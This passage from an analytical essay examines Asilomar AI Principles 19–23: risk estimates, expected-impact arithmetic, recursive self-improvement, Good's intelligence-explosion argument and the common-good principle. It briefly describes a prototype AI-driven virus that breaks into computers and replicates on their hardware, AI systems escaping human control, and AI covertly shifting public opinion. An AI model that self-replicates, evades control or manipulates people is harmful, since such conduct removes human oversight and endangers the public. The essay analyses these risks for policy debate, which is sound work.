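LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the principles, is the best-known sceptic about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most of these scores, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he thinks LLMs are useful and good at handling sequences of symbols but will not lead to real intelligence. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a company that takes another approach. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

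One of LeCun's arguments that text alone can never produce human-level AI compares the data a model trains on with the data a child sees. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, sets out the arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. Nearly all the public text on the internet therefore amounts to no more raw data than a small child has seen.

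The sum is right, but the conclusion does not follow directly from it. Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, since one moment of vision looks much like the next, while text condenses what people have already worked out. Children born blind also develop human-level intelligence, with far less visual data. LeCun's argument about action is separate. He said in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions before it can act sensibly, and that LLMs cannot do this. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest form of that claim, because a player has to learn what its own moves do. They are less relevant to his other example, that nobody has built a robot that can do what a cat can.

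LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that uses video and other sensory data to learn how the world changes, and can then predict the effects of an action. Fortune reported that his version works with objects and concepts and does not try to predict every pixel. He told Shaastra in *The future of AI is not LLMs* that human-level intelligence could come within the decade "if we are lucky".

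LeCun does not put a ceiling on AI at the human level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects the term AGI on the grounds that humans are not general. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, the greatest chess player in history, who plays badly by a computer's standards. The paper proposes aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. The only limit it defends is on breadth. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem, and infers that a system with finite resources has to specialise. Because the paper argues for this limit from a stated premise, it is hardly the kind of assumption that Principle 19 warns against.

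LeCun's scepticism about LLMs is therefore a claim about one method, paired with a forecast about timing. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that when he was asked in February 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. None of this conflicts with Principle 19, but "never" is a strong assumption about LLMs, and it could mislead a regulator who used it as a reason not to plan for more capable ones. Companies also now train their models on images and by trial and error, so a limit on learning from text alone might not apply to their products.

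### Importance

Principle 20 combines a duty with a forecast that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". Because of the word "could", anyone who thinks such a change has some real chance of happening can agree with the forecast. FLI's 2023 pause letter quoted this principle.

Toby Walsh objected that the principle would fit any technology that changes society. He told Conn, in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), that it would have been true of the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and that people had planned badly for several of those. His objection shows that the principle is not specific to AI, but does not make it wrong. Walsh concluded that once people accept that AI will be groundbreaking, everything that should apply to a groundbreaking technology should apply to AI.

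The duty is to plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", meaning in proportion to the size of the change. Signatories disagreed about how much that was. Yampolskiy thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, which would put no upper limit on the care and resources required. Bart Selman wanted scientists to discuss the issue and work out safety guidelines, but did not think everyone on Earth had to be concerned. Banavar strongly supported the principle because he expected AI that works alongside people to transform medicine, education and environmental protection. He considered autonomous AI "too far out", so his support had little to do with superintelligence.

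Anca Dragan was more specific about what the planning should involve. Engineers usually build an AI system to maximise a measure of success, or utility, and assume that somebody will specify that measure correctly. She told Conn that even experts cannot do this reliably, and that a system pursuing a badly specified goal may produce surprising results. She thought research should redefine the problem so that a system no longer depends on a perfect statement of what people want.

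### Expected impact

Principle 21 is more precise because it ties effort to "expected impact", which in the standard sense means probability times harm. The following comparison of three hypothetical risks counts only deaths.

| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| 50% | 1 million | 500,000 |

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a risk with a 50% chance of killing a million people. If it keeps spending in strict proportion to expected deaths, it should spend $160 billion on a 1% chance of human extinction but only $1.6 billion on a 0.01% chance. The harm is the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the probability. At 0.00625%, or one chance in 16,000, the extinction risk has the same expected deaths as the 50% risk, and below that probability it should receive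 less money.

People can get a definite answer from Principle 21 only if they already have an estimate of the risk's probability. Two officials who accept the principle and the calculation could still recommend budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred because their estimates differ.

### What experts estimate

The largest survey to collect such estimates from researchers is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

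The survey also covered extremely bad outcomes in general, such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. The figures probably vary because the survey worded its questions about extinction in several ways.

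Individual estimates are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects them, partly from Wikipedia and from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development:

- Yampolskiy: 99.9%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: above 95%
- Elon Musk: 10 to 30%
- Dario Amodei: 10 to 25%
- Yoshua Bengio: 20%
- LeCun: below 0.01%

Some of these people gave figures for extinction and others for a permanent loss of power or a civilisational disaster, often with no time limit. Amodei's figure, for example, was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which might leave most people alive.

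Even so, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If all these numbers were probabilities of extinction, LeCun's would imply fewer than 800,000 expected deaths, the survey median 400 million and Yampolskiy's almost 8 billion. All three estimates are compatible with Principle 21, which does not specify which one to use.

The public may differ from the experts again. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a version of the 2023 question, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion. They had chosen to attend a talk on existential risk, and they answered a slightly different wording more than two years later. Their answers are better evidence of how much estimates depend on who gives them than of how dangerous AI is.

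### Objections to acting on small probabilities

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the extreme version of Lin's worry about remote but enormous harms. If we weigh a reward by multiplying its size by its probability, a stranger can always justify a demand for money by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely he is to pay.

Selman answered that the probability of an AI catastrophe was certainly not zero and the impact could be very high, so part of the research community should take it seriously. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as adding that this did not mean everybody. A more direct answer is that Lin's 0.000001% is far below the estimates researchers give. The survey median of 5% is five million times higher. People routinely prepare for events much less likely than 5%, as when they insure a house against fire.

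Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, so the 5% is a judgement that isn't based on past cases. Some of the researchers may have had no firm view and picked a small round number. A sceptic could therefore accept that a 5% risk would justify a great effort, but deny that the survey has measured anything.

The usual reply is that whoever sets a budget acts as if some number were true, even if they refuse to give one. A planner who could not choose between 1% and 0.01% might give each equal weight. The average is 0.505%, or about 40 million expected deaths, roughly half the number implied by the higher estimate. Uncertainty is then a reason to act, since the chance that the pessimists are right accounts for almost all of the expected harm. An obvious weakness of this method is that anyone can raise the average by naming a very high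 figure. In the 2023 survey, a planner who used the mean would count more than three times as many expected deaths as one who used the median.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Principle 21, telling Conn that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, not to the size of the risk. Suppose $1 billion could either reduce a risk with 80 million expected deaths by a thousandth or halve a risk with 500,000 expected deaths. The money would prevent 80,000 expected deaths in the first case and 250,000 in the second, so it should go to the smaller risk. Under Principle 21, the larger risk would get more effort, because the principle mentions only expected impact.

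Soares takes the danger seriously and wanted a principle "that has more teeth". In his draft, he warned of enormous risks of accidents worldwide if machines that learn and plan at least as well as people were mishandled. He called for extraordinary care, and for enough trust between research groups that nobody felt pressed to cut corners. His version is clearer about what could go wrong and what researchers should do, but he also states the danger outright. Weld was already uneasy about endorsing a sentence that only implied the danger, so a draft like Soares's might well have failed to reach 90% support.

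### Hibbard's case for more transparency

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and had been a guest at the Puerto Rico conference, accepted Principles 19 and 20 but refused to sign the list because of what he thought followed from them. Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that if AI can transform human life without any known limit, many of its actions will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Principles 7 and 8, which cover explaining harms and court decisions, would not help much because they apply only after somebody has noticed a harm or a verdict.

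Hibbard's main example was persuasion. Many internet services are free because advertisers pay to place messages in them, and some of those messages are political. He expected this business model to continue when people had superintelligent machines as constant companions and children learned to talk by talking with them. Such a system could shift the opinions of a whole community without doing any single thing its members would recognise as harmful. He therefore wanted developers to tell the public the purpose and means of every advanced AI system.

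Hibbard considered the objection that publishing the means might help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that respectable companies also hide bad conduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did to cheat emissions tests. He thought governments could find secret projects by their use of processors, network capacity and electricity, and by their need for data about the world. The second objection was that developers would lose some competitive advantage, which he considered acceptable given the stakes.

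Disclosing "means" is the weak part of Hibbard's proposal. Weld pointed out that researchers find it very hard to tell what a deep neural network has learned, so a company could publish everything it had about a model and the public might still be unable to predict what the model would do. Disclosing purposes is more practical, as is disclosing risk estimates, which Hibbard did not mention. Without risk estimates, nobody outside a company can check whether its efforts are "commensurate" with a danger it has assessed in private.

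## The principles on recursive self-improvement and the common good

Principle 22 covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". People may build such systems only under "strict safety and control measures". The principle does not define these phrases, so its scope depends on how a developer reads them.

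### What Principle 22 covers

The words "designed to" make the builder's intention decisive. A company that sets out to build a system that trains its own successor clearly has to comply, but one that builds a general coding assistant, and later finds its engineers using it to train the next assistant, could argue that it does not. Replacing "designed to" with "able to" would remove that argument, but the principle would then also cover every model good enough to help with AI research, which by 2026 included ordinary commercial products.

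"Could lead" is much broader, because it covers any system with the potential for rapid growth. This breadth makes sense because a rule that applied only after a measured acceleration might come too late. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback between AI and AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress speeding up.

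"Quality or quantity" refers to two ways of getting more work out of AI: better systems, or more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as partly interchangeable. It measures quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score across many benchmarks. Its estimates, which the authors admit are out of date, imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more computing power for running AI researchers. Copying a model is easy, but every copy needs chips to run on, so a company with a fixed supply of hardware can run only a limited number of copies.

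Malicious software can get around that limit by using other people's hardware. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs on their processors. The virus is designed to replicate and could multiply quickly, so it falls under Principle 22 even if it never becomes more capable.

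### Three harder cases

An agent that rewrites its own code fits the wording about self-improvement best. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a report from the technology site Techstrong, cites a self-modifying agent whose score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent's builders intended it to improve itself, so the only question is whether the improvement could become rapid, and the principle gives no figure for that. If such an agent can edit only the software around a language model, such as its tools and instructions, the unchanged model limits how far it can improve. A developer could therefore say that the condition about rapid growth does not apply. A critic could answer that a score two and a half times higher is already rapid growth.

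The second case is a model that writes most of its developer's code under human direction. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark reported that Claude, the company's model, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that humans were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure.

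If the "system" is Claude alone, it does not improve itself, and Anthropic's engineers use it as a tool. Principle 22 would then not apply until no humans took part in improving it. If the system is the whole loop of model, staff and hardware, Anthropic does design it to produce better models. This reading is too broad, because it would also cover chip companies, which have used computers to design better computers for decades. OpenAI's plans are easier to classify, because its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the purpose of such a system would be to improve AI.

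The third case is improvement that nobody designed. Suppose that a company's own discoveries feed back into its research with a strength of 0.6, where anything above 1 makes growth accelerate. A rival's published discoveries add 0.5. Neither company has a self-amplifying system, but together they reach 1.1. *Recursive Criticality* extends its model to several organisations and finds that shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying when no single member is. Each company could truthfully say that it had not designed a system to improve itself rapidly. A government or an industry body could monitor the total, but Principle 22 mentions neither.

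### What "strict" measures might be

The workshop that preceded the conference gives a better idea of what researchers had in mind about self-improvement than the Future of Life Institute's discussion page, where no article title mentions it. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* describes the problem as how a system can modify itself while keeping its safety properties, and lists two projects on it.

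Ramana Kumar was working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Self-reference makes this difficult for a self-improving system. Before switching to a successor, the system would have to prove that the successor's reasoning, which is at least as powerful as its own, is trustworthy. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a complete guarantee of this kind may be impossible. A proof also covers only what the specification states, and nobody has fully specified safe behaviour.

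Bas Steunebrink proposed that a system should make only small changes to itself and test each one. This is practical, and a bad change would be easy to reverse. But 70 improvements of 1% each would double a system's capability, and a test that was adequate for the first version might miss a danger in the last. A developer could adopt Steunebrink's method, Kumar's, or a simple rule that a manager must approve each update, and describe any of them as "strict".

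### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

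Good began the printed paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. But he attached a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bookmate's extract from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes this condition, while the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it, which makes Good sound far more confident about the outcome than he was.

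The inference from "better machines" to an "explosion" is doubtful. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, the successor designs one that is 25% more capable still, and the gain keeps halving. Every generation improves on the last, yet capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. Besides slow experiments and scarce hardware, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists energy, data and human decisions among the possible limits.

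An intelligence explosion could also begin without the ultraintelligent machine that Good assumed. Many AI systems no cleverer than a good human researcher, working around the clock, might speed up AI research long before any of them surpassed every human at everything. A developer that waited for an ultraintelligent machine before applying Principle 22 could miss the start of the process.

### An illustration of fast and slow growth

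Whether growth explodes depends on how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next. A simple equation illustrates this:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is capability, t is time in years, k sets the initial speed and p is the strength of the feedback. The equation is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to AI. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that k is 0.5 a year. When p = 1, the solution is I = e^(kt). Otherwise it is I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)), which gives these results:

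| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.9 years | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | No value |

If p = 0.5, capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 50% a year to 25% by the fourth year. If p = 1, growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If p = 2, capability diverges at two years. No real system can become infinitely capable, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth before then.

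The highest and lowest values differ by only about 5% after six months, which is too little for current AI tests to detect reliably. Fast progress does not establish the value of p either. If k is 1 and p is 0.5, capability reaches 9 after four years, more than in the exponential case above, even though the feedback is weaker. A field can grow quickly because it has plenty of money and staff, whether or not its products are improving themselves.

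According to Conn, the workshop panel on fast, slow or no takeoff consisted of Kumar, Steunebrink, Bart Selman, Stefano Ermon, Toby Walsh, Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In the equation, people who expect a fast takeoff think p will exceed 1 for long enough to matter, while those who expect a slow one think it will stay at or below 1.

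The equation leaves out the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first generation takes a year to double capability, and each later generation doubles it again in half the time of the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, the first four doublings take 22.5 months and the rest take a month each. Capability never becomes infinite, but a year after the fourth doubling it is about 65,000 times its starting level.

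Some growth is also faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, capability might double in the first year, triple in the second and quadruple in the third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this class of growth important and neglected. Such growth matters for Principle 22 because "rapidly increasing quality" remains a serious prospect even if critics are right that an infinite explosion is impossible.

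### How much AI research AI now does

By 2026, companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributed to their own research. Anthropic's figures come from *When AI builds itself*, a survey of its staff, and a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration* and its July launch post for GPT-5.6. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these figures, along with a survey by METR. Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026).

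| Result | Who measured it | Method or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | Its own models rated the work, which people supervised |
| Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at research decisions in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models from 2025 | Anthropic | Comparison with its human researchers |
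| Staff were about four times as productive with Claude | Anthropic | Staff estimated their own gains |
| Internal coding took a share of research computing 100 times larger than six months earlier | OpenAI | Measures use, not results |
| OpenAI had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days | OpenAI | People set the research priorities |
| Technical workers were 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | METR | Workers estimated their own gains |
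| AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues | Only two case studies |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the models and measured themselves. "Led" also does not mean that Claude worked alone. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's 100-fold rise must have started from a share of 1% or less, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The independent study is small, but it suggests that AI was better at carrying out research than at judging what would make a good result.

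Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this contribution was enough for growth to accelerate without any more staff or computing power. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability, measured in ECI points. They estimate 6.5.
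- The extra research effort that each ECI point produces. Nobody has measured this well.

The third quantity would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point. To estimate it, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave researchers no benefit and used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for recent models. That is 9% per point over 16 points, which is below the threshold. A rate of 15% per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

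Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure may be well under 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit per point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate, so growth would already be sustaining itself. Their conclusion that growth is not self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but it depends heavily on a number that researchers dispute.

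An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, without improving as fast at medicine or management. The acceleration could also stop early. If AI makes only one part of training more efficient, and that part accounts for half the cost, training can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI gets. Principle 22 refers to "quality" but does not specify at which tasks, so it is unclear whether a short burst of progress in one kind of programming would count.

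Forecasters disagree about how soon AI progress will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records for the probability that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in the title that it "looks like" the explosion will happen in 2027. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived but could come "before most institutions are prepared".

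People inside the companies, as well as their critics, are now considering the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who served on the Asilomar organising committee. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame, reporting on what appears to be the same paper, said that tentative extrapolations suggested AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

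### Where the wording of Principle 23 comes from

Principle 23 closely follows a sentence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that he called "the common good principle". *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes it.

| Element | Bostrom's principle | Principle 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | "should be developed only" | "should only be developed" |
| Ideals | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | The same words |
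| Beneficiaries | "for the benefit of all of humanity" | "for the benefit of all humanity" |
| Contrast | None | "rather than one state or organization" |

The Asilomar version reverses the order of the two conditions and adds the last phrase. It is also called "Common Good". The Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting does not credit Bostrom, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. Bostrom also attended the workshop, where Krakovna's summary of his work listed "common good" among the aims of policy for advanced AI.

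Rivals can most easily agree to share a prize before they know who will win it, but at that stage few people take the prize seriously enough to negotiate. Bostrom therefore proposed a broad statement of principle, a form of cooperation that people could manage early on.

Principle 23 permits people to build superintelligence, provided that it serves widely shared ideals and benefits everyone. It does not restrict who may build or control the system, so a single company could develop superintelligence in secret and still comply if the system met both conditions.

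### Why everyone should benefit

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give several arguments for sharing the gains. One is that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares any risk that superintelligence will destroy humanity, so it is fair that she also share the benefits if things go well. This argument supports compensating her but not giving her a veto, and Principle 23 does not require anyone's consent either.

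Another argument relies on self-interest. Two rival founders might be equally likely to win $100 billion, with each founder's satisfaction equal to the square root of the number of billions received. If the winner takes everything, each founder's expected satisfaction is half of 10, or 5. If they agree in advance to split the money, each gets the square root of 50, or about 7.1, so both should accept. But a founder with a 90% chance of winning can expect 9 without a deal and should refuse. A participant in the reading group raised this problem without the arithmetic, saying that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand but that a party that gained an advantage was unlikely to share it.

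The third argument is that sharing would cost little if superintelligence created enough wealth. Bostrom and colleagues consider a basic income of $40,000 a year for all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, which would cost about $300 trillion a year, far more than the 2017 world economy of $81 trillion. If the economy grew 75-fold, that income would take only 5% of output. Growth on that scale is speculative, but the calculation suggests that whether an owner shared anything would matter more than how much they shared.

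### Whose ideals and whose benefit

Lin asks who decides which ideals are "widely shared," which the principle does not specify. A worldwide vote would give the most weight to the most populous countries. Governments could negotiate, but some do not represent their citizens. If a company's staff decided, they would be choosing ideals for everyone else. Even an ideal that nearly everybody accepts, such as fairness, can support opposite policies on tax or inheritance.

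To avoid choosing between moral theories, Bostrom and colleagues look for policies that people with very different values would each have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. For example, someone who cares about equality and someone who merely fears ending up poor could both favour a guaranteed income. This is a workable way to find shared aims, but it would probably find few, and it would not help with questions on which people's values conflict, such as whether to extend human life indefinitely.

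"The benefit of all humanity" is just as hard to judge. If superintelligence made 99% of people ten times richer and 1% poorer, the average person would gain enormously, but not everybody would benefit. The answer can also depend on timing. A project with a 5% chance of killing everyone might look like a good bet for each person in advance, but it would benefit nobody if everyone died. The principle does not specify whether a developer should count average or individual gains, or expected or actual ones.

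### A company or state in the lead

Principle 23 matters most if one developer gets far ahead, which depends partly on how fast AI improves. In the growth illustration, suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind. If p = 1, the leader's capability stays about 13% higher. If p = 2, it is 50% higher after 1.5 years and three and a half times as high after 1.9 years. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in his comments for the reading group that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve quickly. If progress is long and incremental, rivals have time to catch up, and a company that tried to keep everything for itself would be less dangerous.

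If the leader were far ahead, however, almost everything would depend on its intentions. *alignment to evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an organisation able to direct a superintelligence will get whatever outcome it picks, so the future will be good for everybody only if that organisation is committed to the common good. A leader that took Principle 23 seriously might publish a plan for sharing the gains and let outsiders check its progress. The principle does not mention either step, and it contains no instruction to slow down. Two rivals could each sincerely claim to be racing for the benefit of humanity if each believed that the other would use superintelligence badly.

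Bostrom and colleagues even consider deliberately giving one actor a decisive advantage, which they argue might let it prevent a catastrophe that several powerful actors would otherwise cause. This could satisfy Principle 23 if everyone benefited, but it would put the whole world under one organisation's protection and, presumably, its control.

### Should the principle have been a ban?

Some critics think nobody should build superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to control it, and in 2025 FLI itself called for such a prohibition. On this view, Principle 23 wrongly treats a good purpose as enough, because a developer with good intentions that loses control of its system benefits no one.

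The best reply is that Principle 23 already forbids building a system that would probably escape human control, because building it cannot be for the benefit of all humanity. The principle also allows development once the danger has passed, whereas a permanent ban would give up the medical advances and longer lives that Bostrom and colleagues hope for. The weakness of this reply is that the developer decides whether its own system is safe enough, while a prohibition would require it to persuade somebody else first.

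### Is it too vague to break?

A company can nearly always describe its work as beneficial, and almost any ethical aim has wide support if worded broadly enough. Hibbard objected that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably, and that history has many examples of misplaced trust.

A government that built superintelligence to dominate other countries would still plainly breach Principle 23, as would a company that arranged for its owners to keep all the gains. A general principle can also lead to more precise promises. For example, a company could commit now to giving away half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. This would cost it nothing today, and if it later made a profit of $3 trillion in a year, anyone could check whether it had given away the $1 trillion it owed.

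## What a signature committed people to, and whether voluntary codes change behaviour

On the form for signing the Asilomar Principles, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites people to "demonstrate your support for this open letter" by adding their names as individuals. FLI asked nothing more of signatories. It set no deadline or penalty and appointed nobody to monitor their conduct. It describes no procedure for withdrawing, although a signatory could presumably write to its address for corrections.

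### Endorsing, promising and being bound

A resident who signs a petition for less traffic in her town endorses a view. If she promises to cycle to work every Monday, her neighbours can check whether she does. If she signs a lease that forbids her to keep a car, her landlord can take her to court if she gets one.

The Asilomar Principles are closest to a petition. Most of them state what "should" happen, and none begins with "I will". By contrast, signatories of FLI's 2018 weapons pledge declared that they would neither take part in nor support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. An engineer who signed that pledge and then helped to build such a weapon would have broken a promise. If she had instead signed the Asilomar Principles and then joined a company that cut corners on safety, she would have hypocritically acted against a view she had endorsed, but she would not have broken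 a promise.

Some of the principles come closer to a promise. The "we" in Principle 19 naturally includes the signer, and a developer who endorses a rule about developers, such as Principle 5, invites others to hold her to it. The practical effect of her signature depends on her job. A chief executive could order a whole company to comply, while a junior researcher could only argue for compliance or resign.

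A court would find little to enforce in a signature on FLI's form. A contract normally needs a definite promise, something given in exchange and an intention to be legally bound, and signing the form involves none of these. The principles could still have indirect legal effects. For example, a company that falsely advertised its products as complying with them might face a complaint under consumer law for misleading its customers, whether or not it had signed them.

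### The case for non-binding norms

People can agree on non-binding norms quickly. The participants settled the text around a four-day meeting, and FLI published it the same month. Governments often need years to negotiate a treaty, and they would have had to define superintelligence first. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can apply across countries with different legal systems.

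A published norm can also help people who want to behave well. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) mentions that a code gives employees a reason to refuse an unethical instruction. An engineer whose manager tells her to skip a safety test is in a stronger position if she can point to a text the manager has signed. Outside critics can use such a text too. Hibbard, for instance, started from the two principles on transparency when he asked for more transparency.

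### The case against them

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) objects that signing a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" but can immediately improve their reputation. If signing carries no obligations, a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory cares about. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers care about safety and all 100 sign. The chance that a randomly chosen signatory cares is still only 60%. If signatories also had to pay for a yearly outside audit, perhaps 55 of the 60 who care would sign but only five of the other 40, and the chance would rise to 92%.

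Mittelstadt also argues that such declarations give policy-makers a reason not to regulate. This effect is hard to establish for the Asilomar Principles, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them. FLI did not offer the list as a substitute for law, and it later campaigned for binding rules. The objection applies better to codes that companies write for themselves when they face regulation.

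In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles "toothless" because they lack consequences, and concludes that they do not meaningfully reduce the damage AI causes. Whether a text without penalties can change conduct is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on codes other than FLI's.

### An experiment on a code of ethics

McNamara and colleagues studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing. The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and the researchers knew of no earlier test of whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience.

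Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students.

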